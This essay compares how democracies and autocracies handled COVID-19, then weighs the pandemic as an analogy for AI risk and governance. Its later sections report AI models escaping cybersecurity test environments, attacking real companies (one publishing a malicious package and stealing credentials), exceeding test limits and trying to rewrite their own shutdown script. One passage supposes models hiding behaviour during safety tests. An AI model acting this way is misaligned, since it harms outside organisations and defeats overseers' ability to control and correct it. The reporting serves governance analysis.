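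The first year's figures seemed to contradict the claim about capacity. The Loop's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* reported that countries with the weakest state institutions had, on average, lower measured infection and death rates. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) noted that the countries with the best reputations for health security had reported the most deaths. Much of this pattern came from undercounted deaths and younger populations, the same two distortions that made autocracies look good. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, found that more capable states counted their deaths more accurately (a correlation of 0.69) and had older populations (0.75).

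### Capacity and democracy together

Knutsen and Kolvani tested state capacity and regime type together in up to 175 countries. They wanted a measure of democracy that did not already include good administration, so they used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index for 2019 instead of its Liberal Democracy Index. They measured capacity by how V-Dem's experts answered the question: "Are public officials rigorous and impartial in the performance of their duties?" They rescaled the scores so that Libya had 0 and Denmark had 1. For excess deaths, they used estimates by *The Economist* up to 26 September 2021.

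| Correlation with | Official deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount (excess minus official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral democracy | +0.43 | −0.11 | −0.49 |
| Impartial administration | +0.27 | −0.22 | −0.51 |

The 91 countries that scored at least 0.5 for democracy had reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people and missed another 51, for a total of about 167 excess deaths per 100,000. The 81 less democratic countries had reported only 39 but missed 152, for a total of about 191. The more democratic group therefore had about three times the official death rate but a slightly lower excess death rate.

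The results so far support Fukuyama. After adjustment for income, population, density, life expectancy and the share of people over 65, moving from the bottom of the state capacity scale to the top was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000. The same move on the democracy scale was associated with only 20 fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 190 fewer to 150 more.

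But an average can hide an effect that exists only under certain conditions. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here are excess deaths per 100,000 in four invented countries:

| | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 250 | 220 |
| Democracy | 260 | 100 |
| Difference between democracy and autocracy | +10 | −120 |

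Averaging the two differences suggests that democracy prevents 55 deaths per 100,000, which is true of neither pair. A regression can capture the pattern by adding a term that multiplies democracy by capacity:

deaths = 250 + 10 × democracy − 30 × capacity − 130 × (democracy × capacity)

If democracy and capacity are each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the last term applies only to the capable democracy and brings its total to 100.

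Knutsen and Kolvani found this kind of pattern in the real data. Where capacity was lowest, below about the level of Egypt or Bosnia and Herzegovina, more democratic countries had somewhat more excess deaths. In the middle range there was no clear difference. Democracies had clearly fewer deaths than autocracies only where capacity was at least about the level of Mexico or Poland. In the least democratic countries, capacity had no clear link with deaths. The researchers argue that a country needs both democracy and capacity, because elections and a free press make leaders want to prevent deaths and a capable administration lets them do it.

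The interaction had the expected sign in all nine versions of the model, though in some it was significant only at the 10 percent level. A more serious weakness is that *The Economist* estimated deaths in countries without good records from 121 indicators, including V-Dem's scores for liberal democracy and freedom of expression. As Knutsen and Kolvani warn, some of the link between democracy and deaths may therefore come from how the deaths were estimated. Few autocracies have impartial administrations, so the comparison at high capacity also depends heavily on unusual places such as Singapore.

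Impartiality is also an imperfect measure of state capacity. China's mass testing took enormous capacity, which has little to do with whether its officials treat everyone alike. The researchers repeated the analysis with a broader index of state capacity and got similar results, which partly answers this objection.

It is harder to decide whether state capacity is a rival explanation to democracy or a product of it. Journalists, courts and opposition parties expose officials who take bribes or favor their relatives, so democracy may make an administration more impartial over time. Adjusting for impartiality would then hide part of democracy's benefit, just as adjusting for hospitals can. But democracy does not reliably produce a competent state. Before the pandemic, Fukuyama argued in *Why Is Democracy Performing So Poorly?* that building a modern, impersonal state is much harder than creating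 democratic accountability. Democracy is also not necessary for building such a state, since Singapore did so without free elections.

The American states allow a test of capacity within a single national regime. *State capacity and COVID-19 responses* found that policies against the virus significantly reduced death rates only in states with higher capacity. These states also had fewer excess deaths in 2020, even after adjustment for partisanship and demographics. This supports the view that capacity matters in its own right, at least in a democracy.

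### Trust in government and in other people

A country's death rate depends on how many people catch the virus and how many of those infected die. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated both for 177 countries up to 30 September 2021. Worldwide, they estimated 433 infections per 1,000 people and 3.4 deaths per 1,000 infections, which multiply to about 147 deaths per 100,000 people.

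They first adjusted both rates for conditions governments could not quickly change, such as income, altitude and season for infections, and age and body weight for fatality. Then they tested 28 other factors one at a time. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 28 tests would produce one or two false positives by chance (28 × 0.05 = 1.4), so they used a stricter level of about 0.18 percent (5 ÷ 28).

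Countries with more trust in government, more trust between people or less corruption had fewer infections. None of these factors predicted the share of infected people who died. Electoral democracy, government effectiveness, state fragility and populism predicted neither infections nor fatality. If the links with trust were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9 percent of the world's infections (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8 percent). Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4 percent).

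Trust in other people plausibly matters so much because wearing a mask or staying home seems more worthwhile if others do it too. But people trust one another less in unequal and corrupt countries. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their result for trust may instead reflect the effects of equality or honest government. About 60 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

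The result for government effectiveness conflicts with Knutsen and Kolvani's findings less than it seems to. Impartial administration is similar to an absence of corruption, which did predict fewer infections. Testing factors one at a time would also miss an effect of democracy that appears only in capable states.

Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues (2022), in *In trust we trust*, studied weekly excess mortality in 27 European countries in 2020. Nearly all of them were democracies, so regime type can explain little of the variation. Countries with more trust in government had lower excess mortality however strict their rules were, and the effect was about half as large as that of the stringency index. The researchers expected lockdowns to work better where trust was high, but found no significant evidence of this. If anything, strict lockdowns were slightly less effective in those countries and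 mild rules slightly more effective. People who trust their government may follow advice without being forced to, so a lockdown would change their behaviour less.

Trust rises when a government succeeds, so in all such studies high trust may be a result of saving lives rather than a cause. Zaki and colleagues dealt with this by using polls from July 2019 as well as later ones, and found similar results. Bollyky and colleagues used surveys from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government had performed.

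Trust is also hard to measure in autocracies, where people may be afraid to criticize the government to a stranger. If 90 percent of respondents say they trust the government and a fifth of them are hiding their real opinion, the true figure is 72 percent. The same governments often undercount deaths. Together, the two errors can make a country appear to have had high trust and low mortality when it had neither. Adjusting for undercounting helps only as far as the adjustment is accurate. Questions about trust in other people are less politically sensitive, which is a reason to give that result more weight than the one for trust in government.

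### Why preparedness scores failed

The Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first in October 2019. WHO also has a voluntary assessment, the Joint External Evaluation. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both with deaths in the first half of 2020 and found weak positive correlations (0.31 and 0.37), so higher-scoring countries had reported somewhat more deaths. Bollyky and colleagues found that neither score predicted infections or fatality, even with better data. They thought the scores failed to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics, but added that the scores were not designed to predict the outcome of a particular pandemic.

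Later research partly restored confidence in the scores. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed much of the apparently poor showing of highly rated countries to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) linked preparedness to fuller records of infections and deaths, which would make well-prepared countries look worse in official figures. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom the correlation between scores and death rates went from +0.52 early in the pandemic to none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

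The most recent test suggests that the scores mainly reflect wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker and mostly not statistically significant within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging ones. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, whose assessors had already seen part of the pandemic. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and "risk environment", which includes political and economic stability, were significantly linked to deaths in 2021.

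A high score could even do harm if it made a government as complacent as Britain's was in early 2020.

### What SARS and MERS taught

Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam all acted early, and all had dealt with SARS or MERS. The influence of those epidemics is easiest to trace in the laws that Taiwan and South Korea rewrote afterward. But such experience was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response. New Zealand had little of it and did better than almost any other country. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet COVID-19 spread through Canadian care homes in the spring of 2020 with terrible results.

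China had also learned from SARS. Knutsen and Kolvani describe the advanced reporting network it built afterward, which was meant to relay news of outbreaks from doctors to the central government. Authorities in Wuhan still silenced doctors who raised the alarm. South Korea's government had also been secretive during MERS, but its legislators then passed a law requiring disclosure. Two governments can learn the same technical lesson from an epidemic and still differ in their willingness to publish bad news.

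Statistics cannot settle how much past epidemics mattered, because only a handful of places had large SARS outbreaks. Most were in East Asia, where people were used to wearing masks and where, according to Fukuyama, states have long traditions of capable bureaucracy. Evidence from Liberia's Ebola epidemic suggests that experience can also shape later responses by building trust. In surveys cited by Bollyky and colleagues, Liberians who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance from others during the epidemic. The authorities trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on households every day, which helped rebuild confidence in the response.

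### The countries compared

The table compares the strongest and weakest cases on the seven measures. Its last column gives the explanation that best fits the contrast.

| Measure | Did well | Did badly | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Taiwan checked passengers from Wuhan from 31 December 2019 | China reprimanded doctors and confirmed spread between people only on 20 January | Regime type, with past epidemics |
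| Speed | Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam acted by February 2020 | Britain waited until mid-March; Belarus never had a national lockdown | Past epidemics and leadership |
| Compliance | Taiwan and South Korea kept deaths low through 2021 without a national lockdown | Many Russians refused their own country's vaccine; refusal in the United States followed party lines | Trust |
| Honest counting | The United States had an undercount ratio of 1.1 | The ratio was 2.1 in Mexico, 4.5 in Russia and about 14 in Belarus | Regime type and capacity |
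| Correction of mistakes | Singapore planned its exit from strict controls by June 2021 | China lost about nine months before its exit | Leadership |
| Invention of remedies | The United States, Germany and Britain produced well-tested vaccines; Cuba made its own | Japan and France had none of their own for the first campaigns | Earlier research and money |
| Deaths | New Zealand had 20 to 55 excess deaths per 100,000 in 2020–2023 | The United States had roughly 380; Peru had 946 by December 2022 | No single factor |

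The evidence that regime type mattered is strongest for how honestly countries counted their deaths. After adjusting for income, age and similar factors, Knutsen and Kolvani found that moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top was associated with about 150 fewer uncounted deaths per 100,000 people. The same move on the state capacity scale was associated with about 190 fewer. Weak capacity probably explains much of Mexico's undercount, while concealment probably explains much of Belarus's.

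The evidence on early warning comes from a single outbreak, since only China could give the first alarm. China and Taiwan also acted differently partly because China's government had bad news to report, while Taiwan's had good reason to distrust it. Still, the means that delayed the news in China, such as police reprimands and a ban on publishing, are much harder to use where courts and the press are independent.

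Taiwan and Singapore responded quickly to COVID-19, while Britain and Belarus responded slowly, so the speed of response did not follow the division between democracies and autocracies. State capacity does not explain Britain's delay either, since Britain had a capable state. Compliance also varied within regime types. China's government got people to obey lockdowns through close enforcement, which required capacity more than trust.

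Singapore planned its exit from strict COVID controls much earlier than China did. Xi's personal commitment to zero-COVID explains this difference better than state capacity or regime type. Regime type does affect how a country can correct a leader's bad policy. American and Brazilian voters could remove their presidents at scheduled elections, though these came late, while Tanzania's policy changed only after President Magufuli died.

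Deaths are the hardest measure to explain, because countries with one advantage tend to have others. New Zealand had a capable state, high trust, free elections and geographic isolation, so its record alone cannot show how much each contributed.

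## Arguments over whether COVID-19 resembles AI risk

By mid-2020, researchers who worried about AI were asking what the pandemic showed about how governments would handle AI risk. Most of the arguments since then have been about governments in general, and only a few compare democracies with autocracies.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will cause death or disruption on a very large scale. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) sort the dangers into three groups in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. Malicious use includes designing a pathogen with AI's help. Malfunctions include an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target. Systemic risks arise when banks, hospitals and food distributors all depend on the same few AI providers and could fail together. Some people reserve the term "catastrophic risk" for worse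 outcomes. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, used it for "species-ending outcomes" in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026).

"Takeoff" is the transition from limited AI to systems that transform the whole economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than 20 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. In a fast takeoff, AI could go from minor importance to overwhelming power with little or no warning from earlier growth.

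### Krakovna's argument

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that most institutions had wasted the opportunities the pandemic gave them to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger was serious. A slow AI takeoff seems safer because it gives people time to do these same three things.

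Governments had learned some useful lessons from SARS, but did not adapt them well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Precautions that work for weaker AI might likewise fail for general AI, meaning systems that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Western governments also had at least a month of warning while the epidemic spread in China, and experts had described the danger for years. Yet most of these governments did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, though both were cheap. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for how governments would handle a less tangible danger such as AI.

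Agreement that the virus was a serious threat also came late. Some people still dismissed it as "overblown" in March 2020, and anyone who acted before there was agreement risked looking panicky. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because skeptics can dismiss each advance as not real AI. There might be no agreement until general AI had arrived, when it could be too late. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

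A follow-up comment written after Omicron appeared added that Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Britain and Canada later banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading at home. But the comment noted that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so practice may help, at least with dangers that resemble earlier ones.

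Krakovna's argument applies to both democracies and autocracies, since Britain and Belarus both ignored warnings. Taiwan and South Korea were exceptions, having rewritten their laws after SARS and MERS hurt them directly. If countries learn about AI in the same way, many will take precautions only after an accident of their own.

### The replies

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), thought a slow takeoff would differ from the pandemic in important ways. The pandemic brought new problems, such as a mask shortage so widespread that countries could not simply buy masks from an unaffected one. But he expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI grew more powerful, so people could study them in advance. Krakovna answered that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage. Another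 participant pointed out that governments had also failed at problems they already understood, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point.

Shah also expected institutions to have more time to respond to AI. Most took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus whose infections doubled within days. He argued that a slow AI takeoff would leave years for decisions, but acknowledged that AI might never produce the kind of obvious emergency that makes governments hurry.

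Shah's most important argument was that researchers can look for failures in weak AI systems and correct the causes before anyone builds powerful ones, whereas governments in 2020 had to respond to a virus that already existed. Krakovna replied that people can also make pandemics less likely, by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but said such steps could not eliminate pandemics, while he thought people could agree not to build powerful AI systems if alignment turned out to be impossible. The pandemic gives little reason to expect such an agreement, since governments could not even agree to share information about a virus that threatened them all. A single developer who refused to stop could also undo everyone else's restraint.

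Another critic thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly in a world that had been paying little attention to it. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the economy's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. One reply was that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning.

Krakovna then refined her comparison, suggesting that the response in 2020 resembled an AI takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation in earlier years resembled a slow one. If so, the laws that Taiwan and South Korea passed after earlier epidemics are better evidence about a slow takeoff than the dates of lockdowns are. Krakovna still doubted that visible AI would lead people to agree about the danger. People with a robot at home might think it exaggerated because their own robot had never tried to take over the world.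 But she was "not very confident in this analogy overall", and the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

### Arguments about the form of government

The computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that AI risk would become politicized and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct an effective response. He thought competent institutions would therefore require large reforms of democratic politics. He was pessimistic about such reforms because people would already have made any easy improvements. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions was very hard, but thought AI itself might help.

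Vaccine refusal in the United States followed party lines, which supports Dai's prediction. But this does not show that autocracies would do better, since Xi Jinping politicized zero-COVID too, by making it a matter of loyalty.

In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021), Leigh argues that populists reject the strong science, effective institutions, international engagement and cooperation that countries need to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. He also argues that populists distract people from the future. Global Geneva's *Global preparedness addressing long term risks* quotes him comparing this to a bar fight, during which nobody thinks about a retirement fund. Leigh admitted that he had started thinking about the long term only because of the pandemic.

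The evidence from COVID-19 only partly supports this, because most populist leaders took the virus seriously. Politicians who aren't populists also neglect distant dangers. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*, a review of Leigh's book, former Australian foreign minister Evans (2022) remarks that most politicians spend little time thinking about human extinction. A populist who distrusts large technology companies might even regulate AI more strictly than other politicians would. Leigh's remedies include compulsory voting, independently drawn electoral districts and limits on exporting facial recognition technology. These might make a democracy harder to dismantle, but populists often win fair elections, and the remedies do little about the job insecurity and rapid change that he thinks help them win.

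A broader argument is that democracies are better prepared for global catastrophes. Democracies such as Switzerland, Britain and New Zealand publish national risk assessments that cover some of these dangers, so outsiders can point out what is missing. New Zealand's assessment drew harsh criticism once the government stopped keeping it secret. Democracies can also hold citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people studies an issue and recommends policies. Climate assemblies in the European Union have generally proposed stricter rules than their governments had adopted.

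This is weak evidence about how a government will act in an emergency. British officials believed in early 2020 that the country was well prepared, despite its published assessments. Autocracies may have secret assessments, and the assemblies show what citizens recommend after long study, not what governments do. The pandemic better supports the narrower point about openness, because democracies published more honest death counts on average.

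### Shumer's comparison with February 2020

The analogy reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling for a virus seemed eccentric and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He thought AI had reached the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". He wrote mainly about jobs, and advised individuals to learn to use the best AI tools, build up savings and be careful about debt.

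Kahn (2026) reported in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* that the essay drew more than 55 million views within a day. Kahn objected that programming is unusually easy to automate because computers can test whether software works, but no such test exists for a legal argument or a medical treatment plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Kahn that the essay was "weaponized hype", but granted in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that something had changed in the newest systems. Objections about what AI cannot yet do become outdated quickly, and they challenge Shumer's timing more than his analogy. Other critics called the essay a disguised advertisement, according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*.

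Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, challenged the analogy itself. COVID-19 cases could not grow exponentially forever, because the virus would run out of people to infect. They followed a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off:

growth rate = r × (1 − share of the eventual total already reached)

Coogan expected AI's power to keep growing for much longer, but its effects on daily life to come in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

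The shape of the curve is less reassuring than Coogan suggests. When an epidemic has reached 1 percent of its eventual size, it is still growing at 99 percent of the exponential rate. Someone looking at the figures in February 2020 could not have told exponential growth from growth that would level off, and millions of people died before it did. Coogan is more persuasive when he says that AI's effects will be uneven. Anyone could catch COVID-19, but new programming tools affect a software engineer much sooner than a surgeon. His point applies to the job losses Shumer describes, but not to a pathogen that someone designs with AI.

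Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, points out that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas markets, regulation and legal liability affect how AI spreads. That is true of the virus, but institutions strongly affected how many people it killed. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, another reply to Shumer, argue that comparing AI to a pandemic that killed millions spreads fear and pressures legislators to restrict a useful technology. They add that people's precautions against COVID-19 were poorly judged. Their warning about excessive restrictions is reasonable, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

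### A crisis as the occasion for global rules

Wilkinson and colleagues draw a different lesson from the pandemic. They argue that binding global rules for AI are nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first and private companies control the most advanced systems. A crisis might make such rules possible. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks.

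Chatham House's analysis compares COVID-19 with two other crises and treats it as the failure to avoid repeating. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks in all the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks were already in place to respond. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. The attack led Britain to centralize its response to cyberattacks but produced few international rules, because no institution had the authority to make them.

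The pandemic did far more harm than WannaCry, but governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, experts became politically divisive, and WHO could not compel anyone to cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare draft treaties, methods for shutting down AI models and private channels between rivals before a crisis. They also recommend emergency powers with democratic oversight and triggers defined in advance, which resembles Stasavage's preference for narrow emergency powers. The rest of their advice applies to any form of government.

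Their claim that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international structure is slightly too harsh, since governments amended the International Health Regulations and adopted a treaty, though it is still unfinished. Three cases also cannot show which conditions matter most. A more serious problem is that the strategy needs a crisis bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough to leave them able to act, so it would not help if the first great AI disaster were irreversible.

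### How AI differs from a virus

| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nobody planned the pandemic | Companies build it on purpose |
| Benefits | Spreading the virus helped almost nobody | It promises profit and military power |
| Control | Nobody controlled the virus once it had spread | A few companies control the most capable systems |
| Reaction to countermeasures | The virus changed through mutation and natural selection | AI might understand a countermeasure and plan around it |

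Companies build AI deliberately, so they can slow its development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments on a slowdown from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. This strengthens Shah's argument that prevention is more feasible for AI than for a pandemic.

But profit and military power give governments and companies reasons to keep developing AI. In May 2026, Leigh warned that a government or corporation with AI far beyond human ability could gain an overwhelming strategic advantage (AAP, *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*). New Zealand could protect its people from COVID-19 by closing its border, even while other countries let the virus spread, but a country that slowed its own AI development would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere. For this reason, *How the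 UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to support global safeguards.

The United States and China both resist binding limits on AI, despite their different forms of government. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the American government prefers to shield its industry from regulation. China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, to outsiders. This resembles its refusal to share records from Wuhan's laboratories with WHO, but the American position shows that autocracy is not the only obstacle to binding limits.

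Because AI is concentrated in a few companies, governing it requires different powers than containing a virus. China's ability to enforce rules on nearly every street was a great advantage against COVID-19, but supervising a handful of companies requires technical experts and access to information. The companies hold most of the data on what their systems can do and how they fail. Researchers could use excess mortality to expose a false COVID-19 death count, but there is no comparable independent record of dangerous failures inside an AI company. Early warning may therefore depend on whether employees can speak publicly, as it depended on whether doctors could in Wuhan. Democracies give employees more legal protection, but commercial and military secrecy could weaken that advantage.

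An advanced AI might recognize a safety test and hide what it would do afterward. Passing the test would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a successful vaccine trial was, because the virus could not recognize a clinical trial and behave differently during it.

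## AI governance in 2025 and 2026, judged by the same measures

No study has yet compared how democracies and autocracies handle AI catastrophes, because no AI accident has come close to the pandemic's scale. Deaths therefore cannot serve as a measure. The other six measures can be used, at least roughly, but the comparison covers very few countries. Nearly every government faced the coronavirus, while most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Differences between the two countries may reflect their companies or technology more than their forms of government.

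### Who disclosed the break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software flaw and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to check its own records, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By 24 July it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

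In these tests, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model stole credentials from that scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

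More disclosures followed:

| Developer | What happened | Who disclosed or confirmed it | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Models entered three organizations' systems | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Two models took 19 actions beyond the limits of British government tests | UK AI Security Institute | Early August |
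| Meta | A model hacked another company | Meta | Early August |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 left a test environment but attacked no outside company | Frontier Security, an American firm | Early August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Google | September |
| Anthropic | A fourth break-in, dating from January | Anthropic | September |
| MiniMax (China) | M4 showed it could escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure | MiniMax | December |

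The British tests deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). The Indian Express reported Google's case.

Anthropic responded quickly once it knew. But the earliest of its July cases dated from April, and the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. It did not find the January break-in until August. These delays came mainly from a failure to look, whereas officials in Wuhan knew of the danger and ordered doctors and laboratories to keep quiet.

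The companies may have had selfish reasons to give these warnings. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". An advertisement can still be an early warning, but a company that wants to promote its product will be less eager to disclose failures that make the product look bad.

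Chinese developers have disclosed less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and the report gives no matching figure for American developers. Moonshot did not immediately comment when Frontier Security described Kimi K3's escape (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). MiniMax's announcement shows that Chinese companies can publish unflattering results (Ma, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

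Chinese authorities may know more than the public does. Since 2022 large platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the government, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to it within hours. China also had a fast reporting network for epidemics in 2019, but that network did not get news of the outbreak out of the country. The pandemic's finding on early warning should therefore partly apply to AI. A Chinese engineer who reported an accident that embarrassed the state could face the same treatment as Li Wenliang. American engineers are safer from the police, but their companies have largely decided for themselves what to publish.

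### How quickly governments made rules

The European Union passed the broadest AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, then delayed much of it. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules mostly concern discrimination and product safety, so the delay has limited bearing on catastrophic risk. Separate duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

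The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. In September 2026 he had AI executives sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The government tests models, but Kornbluh objects in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the testing is secret and voluntary. She puts the testing center's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh is campaigning for regulation, but the budgets alone suggest that the government could check little.

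California has gone further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if someone is hurt or killed, so it probably didn't cover the July break-ins.

Britain has no general AI law either. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation, and the government plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

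China made binding rules first. Its internet regulator set up the algorithm registry in March 2022, then added rules for AI-generated video and speech and for generative AI services (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). Major updates can trigger a security review. In February 2025 the government listed AI among the risks to monitor in its national emergency plan. But the registry covers systems that can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", so China's early start partly reflects fear of dissent.

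Chinese companies still write many of their own rules on catastrophic risk. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. In each area the company compares a new model with existing ones. It can release a model weaker than the best downloadable model after ordinary safety tests, but it must demonstrate a margin of safety before publishing the weights of one that matches the world's leading models. An internal committee makes these release decisions. Liu (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, doubts that companies will enforce such promises when they conflict with profit.

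The studies of lockdowns found no consistent difference in speed between democracies and autocracies, and the same seems likely for AI. The EU and the United States are both democratic, but they differ more in their general approach to regulation than either Britain or the EU differs from China in willingness to make rules.

### Compliance by a few companies

During the pandemic, the same restrictions reduced movement less in autocracies than in democracies, but that finding probably does not apply to AI. A lockdown fails if millions ignore it, but rules for the most powerful models bind only a few companies, whose data centers a government can find and whose managers it can punish. Public trust matters much less, and coercion may work better than it did on households. China's government can stop a project without much fear of a court challenge, while American companies can sue the regulator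 and fund its opponents.

Coercion is more useful for stopping work than for finding out whether it is safe. A police officer can see that a street is empty, but an inspector who reads a safety report has to rely on the people who ran the tests. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that Chinese officials have reason to manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. Companies in any country that assess their own models have a similar reason.

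The number of people who must comply also rises sharply once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the company's filters. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with such filters and 40 percent without them. No government could reliably enforce safety rules on everyone who had downloaded such a model. China's power over companies is therefore most useful before release, and its leading developers have so far published the weights of many of their best models.

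### Counting near misses

AI accidents have no equivalent of excess mortality, because nobody knows how many break-ins to expect in a normal year.

Even a company that wants an honest count can get it wrong. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, one of four, because it left out some test runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. It then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious, but it relied on Anthropic's own model to judge related models.

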